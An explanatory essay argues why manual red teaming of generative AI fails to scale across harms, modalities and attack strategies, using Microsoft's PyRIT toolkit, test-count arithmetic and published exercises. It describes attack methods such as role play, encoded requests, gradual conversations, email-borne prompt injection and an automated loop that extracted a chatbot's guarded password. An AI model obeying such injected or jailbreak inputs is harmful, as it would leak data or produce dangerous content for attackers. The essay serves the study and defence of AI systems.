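# Why manual red teaming of generative AI does not scale across harms, modalities and attack strategies

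## What red teaming is and why manual probing was judged too slow

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, as an adversary or an unlucky user might, to find its failures. In computer security, the term has long meant systematic attacks in search of vulnerabilities. After large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, arrived, it came to cover many looser kinds of probing, according to Microsoft's guide for developers, *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*. Red teams now test generative AI more broadly, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request.

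In manual red teaming, people write the inputs and judge the outputs. In automated red teaming, software, usually another language model, does the writing, the judging or both. In February 2024 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products before release, argued that manual red teaming is too slow for generative AI, but that automation does not replace it.

### One attempt, from goal to judgment

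Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot and wants to know whether it will produce violent content. The chatbot is the target, and violence is the harm category, a named type of bad outcome to test for. Someone first has to decide what counts as violent. In the documentation for its content filters, Microsoft includes language about weapons and about physical actions meant to hurt or kill, and grades it as safe, low, medium or high. A fight scene in a novel rates low if it does not glorify the violence, while praise for a terrorist attack rates high. Say the company treats a medium or high rating as a failure.

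A tester now sets a goal, such as getting the chatbot to glorify an attack on a crowd. The chatbot will probably refuse a blunt request, so the tester picks an attack strategy, a general way of trying to make a system fail. Common families include role play, re-encoding a request so it looks unlike the ones the model learned to refuse, and a gradual conversation that begins innocently. The tester chooses role play and types a message (the input), and the chatbot replies (the output). A scorer decides whether the reply counts as a failure. Here the scorer is the tester, but it could be a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a second language model. If the chatbot has produced what its developers trained it to refuse, the tester has found a jailbreak. The tester logs the date, the exact input, the output and an identifier so that colleagues can reproduce the result, and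 starts on the next attempt.

Judging whether an attack succeeded is often the hard part of red teaming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot in which testers tried, among other things, to make chatbots reveal the plots of television shows such as *Friends*, a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. NIST (2025) then had annotators read the pilot's 508 dialogues and say whether the application had broken its rules. In the uncalibrated ratings, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times, so about 15% of the answers were undecided.

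Red teams usually report results as an attack success rate, which means little unless they also state the denominator. For example, a tester who tries ten times to achieve one goal and succeeds once has a success rate of 10% if the denominator is attempts, but 100% if it is goals.

The chatbot example tests one combination of harm category (violence), modality (text, rather than audio, images or video), deployment and attack strategy (role play). Deployment means whether the model runs on its own or inside a product with data, tools or other software. Coverage is the share of a stated set of such combinations that testers have tried. The set comes from the threat model, which lists the harms, attackers and settings that a test is meant to cover. A failure that the threat model leaves out is a blind spot. For example, testing the chatbot for violence, however thoroughly, won't reveal whether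 it gives dangerous advice to a grieving user.

A threat model should also include people who are not attacking the system, such as the grieving user. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account by Microsoft's red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) distinguish adversarial users from benign users who trigger a failure by accident. They think the accidental failure is probably worse when the harmful output is the same.

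### How it differs from benchmarking

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which makes it good for comparing models and for tracking one model over time. Red teaming is a search for failures that nobody has yet written a question about. NIST's glossary distinguishes "model testing", which uses a pre-defined set of prompts, from "red teaming", which relies on adversarial prompting or stress testing by human testers. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks measure existing notions of harm, so they are little help when a new capability brings a harm that nobody understands yet.

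The two kinds of test also support different conclusions. One violent reply proves that the failure can happen but gives almost no evidence of how often it happens. Microsoft warns developers against treating a red team's examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is. It advises a round of manual red teaming first, to list the harms, followed by systematic measurement. A good find by a red team can thus become an item in the next benchmark.

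Official guidance mostly treats red teaming and automated evaluation separately. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves red teaming out of its scope, though it grants that evaluators can automate some of it, such as tests of whether a model refuses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators. The guidance also warns that automating grading can push evaluators toward whatever a machine can easily score and away from what they wanted to know, a risk that applies to red teaming as well. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, similarly accepts that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

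*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. It observes that researchers proposing automated methods nearly always specify the target queries in advance and vary only the attack algorithm. Such a method can find a new route to a known bad output but has little chance of finding a new kind of bad output. In that respect, it resembles a benchmark with an adaptive attacker. Manual exercises have a version of the same problem, since the instructions organizers give testers also limit which harms they look for.

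The term "red teaming" covers so many activities that saying only that a company "red teamed" its model conveys very little. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) calls the practice a valuable "big-tent idea" but argues that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater".

### Two experiments from 2022

Researchers were weighing people against software before Microsoft made its argument. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had 324 American crowdworkers try to make text-only assistants say harmful things. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. This produced 38,961 attacks, about 35% of them successful by the workers' own ratings. Most workers earned $7.50 to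 $9.50 for five conversations and could finish at least two such sets an hour, so the full set of attacks took no more than about 3,900 hours and very roughly $58,000 to $74,000 in pay. A large developer can afford that, but the work covered only one modality and one chat interface, and about 50 people supplied some 80% of the attacks. The models had trained partly on Python code, yet the researchers saw no attacks aimed at code. Their own informal testing also found role-play attacks that were missing from the data. The success ratings were unreliable too. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Ganguli and colleagues called the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded"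 and said fully manual red teaming was expensive, and possibly slow, at scale.

Seven months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had used a language model as the attacker. Working mainly at DeepMind, they had one model write questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answer them, and a classifier flag the offensive answers. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. They then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, and in the most aggressive setting the rate passed 40%. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", so the model was mostly repeating one approach. Of the 100 phrases in the machine's questions that most often led to offensive replies, 35 never appeared in what paid human attackers had written for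 an earlier data set. Some of that gap is surely due to volume, since the human set held only about 5,000 conversations, and those people were talking to other, much smaller chatbots. Perez and colleagues also noted that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation, however many questions are generated. They offered the method as a complement to manual testing.

The models in both experiments are long obsolete, and their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of current models. The finding relevant to Microsoft's claim is the pattern in what each method missed.

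### Microsoft's argument of February 2024

In August 2023 Microsoft reported that dozens of its experts had spent hundreds of hours probing the new Bing chat before release. It explained that one round of probing was not enough for such a system, because an input that did no harm on one attempt might cause a failure on the next. Developers also kept revising the instructions that steer such a chatbot, so the red team had to test it again.

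Microsoft made the full argument in the post announcing the release of PyRIT, its toolkit for automating red teaming. The argument starts from three ways generative AI differs from the systems red teams previously attacked.

Testers have to look for security failures and social harms at the same time. A red team attacking ordinary software mainly checks whether an intruder can get in or get data out. With a chatbot, the team must also check whether the output is unfair to some group or made up. These problems call for different expertise, so Microsoft's team mixes security specialists with people who work on machine learning and on responsible AI.

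A generative system can also give different outputs for the same input, whereas repeating an attack on traditional software usually gives the same result. The model's replies vary, the surrounding application may process a request differently, and the component that coordinates the system may call different plugins. Small changes in wording affect the output too. If an input causes a failure in one reply out of twenty, a tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of missing the failure.

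Finally, the products differ in design. Some stand alone and others are built into existing applications, and they accept and produce different combinations of text, audio, images and video. A model's vulnerabilities can depend on the product around it. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's email. A scammer can send that user a message with a hidden instruction, which the assistant reads and may obey. This attack, called prompt injection, depends here on the model's access to the inbox, so a red team could not test for it using the same model in a bare chat window.

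Microsoft concludes from these differences that manually testing for every type of harm, in every modality and with every strategy, "can be exceedingly tedious and slow". Even to find one type of risk, such as violent content, in one modality, such as a chat window in a browser, a team has to try several strategies several times each. The work multiplies because each new harm or modality requires its own set of tests.

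The post includes no count of these combinations and no estimate of how long a team would need to test them. It also announces a tool that Microsoft wanted people to adopt. Less than a year later, Bullwinkel and colleagues on the red team made the stronger claim that fully manual testing had become impractical. But they give an additional reason, the number of Microsoft products that now needed testing, which is partly specific to Microsoft, since a company with a single chatbot has less to test.

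A more serious problem is the argument's assumption that every combination is worth trying, since the same red team advises against testing them all. Attacking a small model with requests in an encoding it cannot read would likely waste effort, and a model with only rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need tests for expert-level help with them. Planning can remove many such combinations before testing begins. How many remain depends on the product and on how confident the planners are about what the model cannot do.

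In its post, Microsoft cautioned that manual probing takes time but is "often needed for identifying potential blind spots", and that automation adds scale without replacing it. Microsoft did not explain why software would miss what a person would catch. A plausible reason is that someone must give an automated attacker a goal and a scoring rule before it starts, and both come from the threat model, whereas a person can notice that a reply is wrong in a way nobody had listed. This fits Microsoft's planning guide, which advises starting with open-ended exploration, in which testers document any problem they find, before giving them a list of harms to look for.

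The position therefore contains a coverage claim and a blind-spot claim, which need different evidence. The coverage claim is that manual testers cannot try enough of the relevant combinations in the time available. It would be false if a team of ordinary size could do so, or if most combinations were redundant and a few well-chosen tests could represent the rest.

The blind-spot claim is that automated testing misses failures that people find. The fairest test would give people and software the same target and comparable resources, then compare the failures each found. Counting successes isn't enough, because a program that repeats one trick ten thousand times has still found only one failure. The experiments of 2022 also show that people miss failures too. Ganguli's crowdworkers overlooked code entirely, and Perez's attacking model found phrases that paid human attackers had not used. The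 defensible claim is therefore that people find some failures that software can't.

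## How the number of tests multiplies

Microsoft's coverage claim rests on multiplication. Suppose a product can fail in H harm categories, handles M modalities, comes in D deployments and faces S attack strategies. The number of test combinations is then

N = H × M × D × S

For example, 15 harm categories, 4 modalities (text, audio, images and video), 2 deployments (standalone and integrated) and 10 attack strategies make 15 × 4 × 2 × 10 = 1,200 combinations. An eleventh strategy would add 120 more, because testers would have to try it with every harm in every modality and both deployments.

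Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, the documentation for an automated tool, shows the same arithmetic. Its example has four risk categories with one attack goal in each. The tool sends each goal once as a plain request and once under each of four strategies, which yields 4 × (1 + 4) = 20 pairs of attack and response. With the maximum of 100 goals per category and all 21 listed strategies, the same four categories would produce 8,800 pairs, even though this version of the tool handles only text and single-turn exchanges. Users can also chain two strategies, and since the order matters, 21 strategies allow 420 chains, though many would be pointless. Microsoft (2025) has since extended the tool to AI agents, which gives testers another kind of deployment to cover.

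N depends on how finely someone divides the strategies. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract attacks from 932 research papers and sorted them into 430 types, plus 77 methods for generating attacks. With 430 strategies instead of 10, the illustration would have 51,600 combinations. But fine divisions also inflate the count. The most-cited attack in those papers had 29 different names, and the researchers added some types that no paper had mentioned. A coarse list undercounts, because a label like "role play" covers so many different inputs that testing one reveals little about the rest.

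### How many attempts each combination needs

Generative systems vary their output, so testers have to try each combination more than once. Suppose that each attempt has the same probability p of producing a failure, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt finds nothing with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all find nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to see at least one failure with confidence 1 − α needs that probability to be no larger than α:

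(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α)

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality reverses in the last line because ln(1 − p) is negative. For a failure rate of 5% and 95% confidence, n is at least −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4, so the tester needs 59 attempts. When p is small, n at 95% confidence is about 3/p, so a failure half as common takes about twice as many attempts to find.

The table applies this to the illustration, at two minutes per attempt. Testing in five languages multiplies the number of combinations by five.

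| Case (95% confidence) | Combinations | Attempts for each | Total attempts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language, p = 5% | 1,200 | 59 | 70,800 | 2,360 |
| One language, p = 1% | 1,200 | 299 | 358,800 | 11,960 |
| Five languages, p = 5% | 6,000 | 59 | 354,000 | 11,800 |
| Five languages, p = 1% | 6,000 | 299 | 1,794,000 | 59,800 |

The tests in the first row are tedious but feasible, since ten people working full time could finish them in about six weeks. The tests in the last row would take one person about 30 working years.

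Two minutes is probably too short for a gradual conversation. Ganguli's crowdworkers may have taken up to six minutes for each of theirs, and at that pace the first row would take 7,080 hours. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) gives an estimate for that experiment that implies a minimum of about $1.54 per attack. At that rate, 70,800 attempts would cost around $109,000 and the last row about $2.8 million, although specialists in weapons or medicine would charge far more than crowdworkers. Time is a bigger problem than pay, because a fix for one failure can change the failure rate elsewhere, so the team has to repeat at least some of the work with each new version.

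The 95% confidence also applies to each combination separately. If all 1,200 combinations had a failure rate of 5%, a team making 59 attempts at each would expect to miss the failure in about 58 of them. To have a 95% chance of missing none, it would need 197 attempts at each, or 236,400 in total.

A 5% failure rate is very high for a product with many users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would happen about 100 times a day if users made a million similar requests daily. A tester would need 29,956 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating that for all 1,200 combinations would take about 36 million attempts, or 1.2 million hours by hand. The coverage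 claim is therefore hard to dispute for rare failures, but for common ones it depends on the size of the team and how many of the combinations matter.

### When attempts are not independent

Sending one input 59 times tests only that input. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability, and they found that it varies from query to query. For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

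1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a tester draws each query at random from a fixed pool, the simple formula still works, with p as the average over the pool. But if a person writes 59 variations on one idea, the variations will tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than 59 independent attempts would.

The independence assumption can be far off in practice. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a news report in The Decoder on tests by the security firm Gray Swan, reports that strong prompt injections against that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. It probably rose more slowly because some attack scenarios are much easier than others. The easy ones succeed early, so most of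 the later attempts go into the hard ones. A tester who stops after a hundred failed attempts therefore has weaker evidence than the formula would give.

A long run of failed attacks also provides evidence only about further attacks of the same kind. Under the formula, 6,000 failed attempts would put the success rate of such attacks below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), discussing a case with that many failed prompt injections, warned that they do not guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

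### Which combinations a team can skip

The product formula counts every combination, including pointless ones such as sending encoded requests to a model that cannot decode them. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing tests by starting from the harm a product could do in the real world and working backward to the ways an attacker could cause it. They consider how a model is used as important as what it is capable of. A model that summarizes patient records can do more damage than the same model helping someone write stories, so it deserves more testing.

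Pruning can greatly reduce the number of combinations in the illustration. Suppose the product is a text-only chatbot with a single deployment, running on a small model. The team drops three strategies that rely on encodings the model can't read and two harm categories that require knowledge it lacks. That leaves 13 × 1 × 1 × 7 = 91 combinations. Making 59 attempts at each would take 179 hours, or under five weeks for one tester. People can therefore cover the relevant combinations for a product like this, at least when testing for failures that occur in at least 5% of attempts.

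Testers can skip far fewer combinations for a general assistant that handles all four modalities. Skipping tests that are beyond a model's abilities also becomes less useful as models improve, since they can handle more encodings and subjects. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger of Microsoft's Phi-3 models generally followed instructions better, which may make a model easier to jailbreak as well as more helpful.

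Some combinations are empty because their parts don't fit together. Iyer and colleagues arranged attacks in a grid of four kinds of target and six kinds of technique, and found no attacks in five of the 24 cells. Of the 49 attack types that hide instructions in outside material, 45 aim to hijack a system or its tools, so a team could reasonably start there. But the researchers judged that three of the five empty cells describe coherent attacks that hadn't yet appeared in the papers, so a lack of known attacks is a poor reason to skip a cell permanently.

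Leaving out deployment settings to reduce the number of tests is risky. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a constrained coding environment, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Testing only the coding environment would have missed this vulnerability. Even two settings may be too few. According to a later comparison in VentureBeat, Anthropic published prompt injection results for Opus 4.8 on four surfaces: tool use, coding, computer use and the browser.

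Failures also tend to be correlated across combinations, so some tests are redundant. A role play that gets a model to drop its refusals about violence may well work for hate speech too. Results can also be similar across languages. Microsoft's red team tested Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch after safety training in English alone, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well". That suggests testing four such languages need not take four times the work. They caution that languages with less training data need further study. A team also cannot know that two combinations are redundant until it has tested both on a similar system.

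A team can also vary the effort it puts into the combinations it can't rule out. Suppose it picks the 100 most dangerous of the 1,200 combinations and makes 299 attempts at each, enough to find a failure that occurs 1% of the time. For the other 1,100, it looks only for failures that occur at least 20% of the time, which takes 14 attempts each. The total is 45,300 attempts, or 1,510 hours. That is about a third less than testing every combination equally, and the team has a far better chance of finding the failures that matter most. However, if one of the less dangerous combinations fails 8% of the time, the team has about a 31% chance of missing it in 14 attempts.

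### Pairwise testing

Software engineers have dealt with multiplying configurations for decades. Their standard answer is pairwise testing, which chooses a small set of tests so that every pair of values appears together at least once. The NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of an application that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. There are 72 possible configurations, but ten tests cover every pair because each test checks ten pairs.

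Pairwise testing works if most failures depend on only one or two factors. In data from a NASA application, 67% of failures depended on a single value, 93% on at most two and 98% on at most three. Kuhn and colleagues examined other systems too, including medical devices, a browser and a server, and found no failure that depended on more than six. They warn that pairwise testing can still miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, so it is not enough for critical software.

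In the red teaming illustration, a pairwise set needs 150 tests, one for each pairing of the 15 harms with the 10 strategies. The team can cover every other pair by rotating the modalities and deployments through those same tests. At 59 attempts per test, the set takes 8,850 attempts, or 295 hours, an eighth of the full total.

The smaller set of tests can miss interactions among three factors. There are 15 × 10 × 4 = 600 triples of harm, strategy and modality, and each test covers only one, so 150 tests leave 450 untested. The team might try role play for violent content in text but never in audio. Covering all the triples takes at least 600 tests, half of the original 1,200. Kuhn and colleagues' larger reductions come from problems with many factors that have few values each. Ten on/off settings, for instance, have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests cover every triple. The number of tests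 needed grows slowly with the number of factors but quickly with the number of values per factor, and red teaming has a few factors with many values each.

To use the method on AI, testers must also divide the possible inputs into discrete values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations of values that appear in a test set, and testers must first divide any continuous factor into a finite number of values. These divisions are rough for attack strategies. Two role plays may have less in common with each other than a role play has with a gradual conversation, but both role plays count as the same value.

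Researchers have adapted combinatorial testing to neural networks. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one method that covers combinations of labels in image classification and another that tracks combinations of neurons, which can take a lot of computation in large models. Work on language models has been more modest. In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023), Garn and colleagues used a combinatorial test set to replace words in a sentence with synonyms, which let them produce varied inputs efficiently.

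*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, by Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, changed its answers to multiple-choice questions when the options were reordered. Four options have 24 possible orders. The researchers used six, chosen so that any three options appeared in every order relative to one another. In several cases, at least half of the reordered versions produced a different answer from the original. This shows that a small, well-chosen set of tests can expose inconsistent behavior in a language model. But the experiment did not involve harmful outputs, and neither work establishes that safety failures usually depend on just one or two factors.

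That assumption is crucial. *TestifAI* (2026), which proposes a different way of testing neural networks, notes that existing combinatorial methods aim for coverage and diversity and do not predict how interactions affect a model's behavior. Larger interactions are of some concern in AI products. One attack by Microsoft's red team stole private data by combining a less widely used language, instructions hidden in outside material and the product's ability to run code. A pairwise set could include each pair of those conditions without combining all three.

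Pairwise testing still seems a sensible way to plan the first round of manual tests. *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (2024) recommends selecting a small set of combinations when each evaluation takes time and human judgment. The team can then spend its remaining hours testing combinations similar to those that failed.

### What automation changes

The total work of testing is roughly N × n × c, where c is the time one attempt takes. Automation mainly lowers c. A program making one attempt per second would finish the 70,800 attempts in under 20 hours and the 1,794,000 attempts in about three weeks, and running several copies at once would shorten both times. But moving from the first row of the table to the last still multiplies the work by about 25, whether software or people do it. The 36 million attempts needed for one-in-10,000 failures would take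 that program more than a year.

A skilled attacker, human or machine, can also reduce n by raising the success rate of each attempt. At a 20% success rate, a tester needs 14 attempts instead of 59, and at 40% only six. But the attacker may raise the rate by repeating whatever works, as Perez's attacking model did. The formula would then give a small n even though the test was very narrow.

Generated inputs may also stop matching the combination they are meant to test. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) checked 150 prompts that software had altered from harmful originals. Of these, 134 (89.3%) kept the harmful intent and 137 (91.3%) stayed in the same safety category. At that rate, a team would need to generate about 66 inputs, on average, to get 59 that still asked for something harmful. Software can easily generate the extra inputs, but if nobody notices the harmless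 ones, the team will count them as attacks that the model resisted.

Jones and colleagues offer a way to reduce the number of attempts further by forecasting rare failures. They estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a modest test set, either by sampling many replies or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest p in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

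That could replace a lot of repeated testing. But the method assumes that future queries come from the same pool as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt, and its estimate is sensitive to the ten queries that happen to score highest. A team would also have to forecast each combination it cared about separately, so the method reduces n but not N.

Once attempts are easy to produce, most of the remaining work is judging the outputs, which software testers call the oracle problem. Kuhn and colleagues remark that generating 1,000 inputs is of little help if nobody can determine the correct output for each. Their easiest solution is to look for crashes, but a chatbot that gives dangerous advice usually shows no sign of malfunction, so a person or a program has to read the reply.

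An automated scorer that is wrong 1% of the time will misjudge about 708 of 70,800 outputs. How much this matters depends on how common real failures are. If 1% of the outputs, or 708, are real failures and the scorer errs equally often on harmful and harmless outputs, it will catch about 701 failures and wrongly flag about 701 harmless outputs, so half of its flags will be wrong. A person checking all 1,402 flagged outputs at two minutes each would need about 47 hours. That is far less than the 2,360 hours needed to check every output, but this manual work still grows with the number of attempts.

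The errors look worse when a team judges each combination separately. A safe combination tested 59 times has a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If all 1,200 combinations were safe, the scorer would still flag about 537 of them. A team therefore can't treat one flag as a finding until someone has read the output.

Real scorers can be much less accurate than 99%. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report 89% accuracy for the detector in their automated system. At that accuracy, a scorer would misjudge 7,788 of the 70,800 outputs. If 1% of the outputs were again real failures, and the error rate were the same for failures and harmless outputs, the scorer would flag about 8,340 outputs, more than 90% of them harmless. Checking all the flagged outputs would take 278 hours. The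 scorer would also miss 78 of the 708 real failures.

Random misses are fairly easy to make up for, since a few more attempts will usually produce another example of the same failure, but systematic misses are harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models adequate for spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, where the team turned to human specialists. If a scorer cannot recognize a dangerous answer about drug doses, it will pass that answer no matter how many attempts are made.

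## What developers' own red teams report

Microsoft's AI Red Team wrote its own software to help it test products before their release dates. The software, PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), began in 2022 as one-off scripts, and Microsoft released it as open source in February 2024. The team has since described how the toolkit works and which tasks people still do. Anthropic and OpenAI publish more recent figures in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

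### How PyRIT runs an attack

Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six components, which testers can use together or separately.

An attack starts from a dataset, either a fixed list of prompts or a set of templates that the software fills in with different requests. A person chooses the contents and therefore what to test for. Converters then alter each prompt. Simple ones swap letters for symbols or apply a cipher, while others use a language model to translate the prompt, rephrase it or change its tone. Some turn text into speech or an image. Applying each of ten converters to 100 prompts can produce 1,000 new ones with no more manual writing.

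The target component delivers the prompt to the system under test and collects the reply. It usually connects to a model, but it can also send an email or place text on a web page for a model to read. A scorer evaluates the reply using a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another language model, and returns a yes or no, a number or a category. Memory stores each exchange, including the prompt before conversion, because a tester reading the log later would struggle to understand an enciphered request.

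The orchestrator runs the other five components. At its simplest, it sends a whole dataset to the target and passes the replies to the scorer. It can also conduct a conversation:

1. A tester gives an attacking model a goal in plain language and tells the scorer what counts as success.
2. The attacking model writes a message, and any converters the tester has chosen alter it.
3. The target replies, and the scorer judges the reply.
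4. If the attack has failed, the attacking model uses the reply to write a new message.
5. The loop ends when the scorer registers a success or the conversation reaches its turn limit.

To demonstrate the loop, the team tested it on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which a chatbot guards a password over ten increasingly hard levels. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the attacking model, PyRIT passed the first four levels. Lopez Munoz and colleagues give no results for the other six. The software worded the prompts and kept trying, but a person supplied the idea for the level-three attack. In the transcript, the tester's instructions to the attacking model already contained the disguise in which the chatbot then gave up the password.

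The scorer also marked partial leaks as successes. At level three, the chatbot had dropped a letter from the password, and in one level-two conversation it gave only a list of the letters that the password contained. A player could easily work out the password from either reply, but a team that counted the scorer's flags without reading the replies would have recorded both as complete successes.

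The toolkit also did not cover every modality. Lopez Munoz and colleagues listed eight kinds of target in October 2024. None of them accepted audio, and none involved video.

### The Copilot exercise

Microsoft's red team tested a Copilot, one of the AI assistants the company builds into its products, for one category of harm in hours instead of weeks. The team generated several thousand malicious prompts and used PyRIT to score the replies.

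Those figures are plausible. At two minutes each, 3,000 prompts would take one person 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The earlier illustration would also require several thousand prompts for one harm category, since 4 modalities, 2 deployments and 10 strategies make 80 combinations, and 59 attempts at each makes 4,720.

However, Microsoft does not describe anyone doing the same test by hand, so the "weeks" may be an estimate. It also does not report how many failures PyRIT found or how many of its flags were wrong. A tester who learns from each reply might have found the same problems with far fewer prompts. The exercise is good evidence that software makes attempts faster, but it does little to show how many more failures the extra attempts reveal.

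A security professional gives PyRIT an initial set of harmful prompts, and a language model generates more from them. The new prompts probably share many of the assumptions behind the first set, so they are likely to miss any harm that nobody thought to include. Microsoft treats the results as a map of "hot spots" for a person to explore, which is a suitable use given this limitation.

The team's total workload is another reason for automating. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it completed over 80 operations, covering more than 100 products, between 2021 and October 2024. If each had taken six weeks, as one well-documented operation did, a team working on one at a time would have needed more than nine years. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a major shift from fully manual probing to automation-supported red teaming, but they don't divide the hours or the findings between the two. The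 operation count is uncertain, because in the same month Lopez Munoz and colleagues credited PyRIT with more than 100 operations. That figure is hard to reconcile with "over 80" and may be a count of products instead.

### The Phi-3 release tests

Microsoft's red teaming of Phi-3, a family of small models it released openly in 2024, is well documented. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report that the red team spent six weeks preparing data and testing candidate versions, including text models and models that also accept images. The work ran in "break-fix" cycles, in which the red team found failures, the developers retrained the model and the red team tested it again.

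The tests covered 15 harm categories, among them weapons of mass destruction, phishing, election information, bias, hate speech, and sexual and violent content. For text, the team imagined attackers at two levels of skill and tried each with single messages and with longer conversations:

| Attacker | Single message | Conversation of five or eight turns |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | Plain requests in English | PyRIT asked for harmful content over several turns |
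| Intermediate | Encodings, translation into less common languages, published jailbreaks | People tried gradual conversations and ways of priming the model to agree |

The team generated, sent and scored over a thousand prompts. Splitting them across 15 harms, two skill levels and two conversation lengths makes 60 groups, with about 17 prompts in each. With 17 independent attempts, a tester has a 42% chance of missing a failure that occurs 5% of the time. Only failures that occur at least 16% of the time would have at least a 95% chance of showing up.

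Dividing the groups further by strategy makes the coverage thinner. The table lists seven strategies, so there were at least 105 pairings of harm and strategy, with about ten prompts each. The image tests presumably shared the same total. But the thousand prompts may not include the manual conversations. If so, the remaining 45 groups averaged about 22 prompts. The team wrote its prompts to provoke harmful replies, and Lopez Munoz and colleagues warn that this inflated the failure rates. Higher failure rates make small samples more useful for finding problems, but they can't show how often those problems would affect ordinary users.

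A manual team could have handled a thousand prompts, which take about 33 hours at two minutes each. Repetition was probably the larger burden, because the team had to rerun the tests on every new candidate model and also tested other companies' open models for comparison. Ten models would take about 333 hours. For Phi-3, automation may have helped more with repeating the tests than with broadening them.

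Harmful output fell in every category after several rounds. This is good evidence that red teaming found failures the developers could fix, but weaker evidence about prompts nobody tried. Lopez Munoz and colleagues also don't separate the failures people found from those PyRIT found.

They also don't explain why people handled the harder conversations. PyRIT included an automated version of the gradual attack by October 2024, so the manual work may have been done before that version was available. Neither attacker profile represents an expert, an omission that is less serious if, as Bullwinkel and colleagues argue, most real attackers aren't experts. In their operations, basic techniques often worked as well as attacks computed from a model's internal workings, and sometimes better.

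### The work Microsoft keeps for people

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against using tools like PyRIT to take people out of the process, partly because their team needs specialists to judge answers about medicine or weapons. This need limits ordinary manual red teaming as much as automation, since a crowdworker is unlikely to know whether a plausible set of laboratory instructions would work.

Cultural knowledge also matters. Most AI research takes place in Western settings, and developers train and test their models mainly in English. A translated test can carry English speakers' assumptions about what is offensive or politically dangerous. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore want people from many backgrounds to help redefine harms for each political and cultural context. If they are right, adding a language takes more work than repeating the same tests in it, because each new setting needs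 a partly new list of harms. But they present this as a problem for future work and describe no case in which local testers caught something that translated prompts had missed.

People also have to think of new harms. As language models became more persuasive, Microsoft's red team asked whether a criminal could use one to run scams. Testers got a model to accept a scammer's objective and connected it to speech software so it could talk with a victim. A program working from existing prompts would not have devised this test, although software could repeat it many times once someone had built it. Microsoft presents the result as a proof of concept and gives no success rate.

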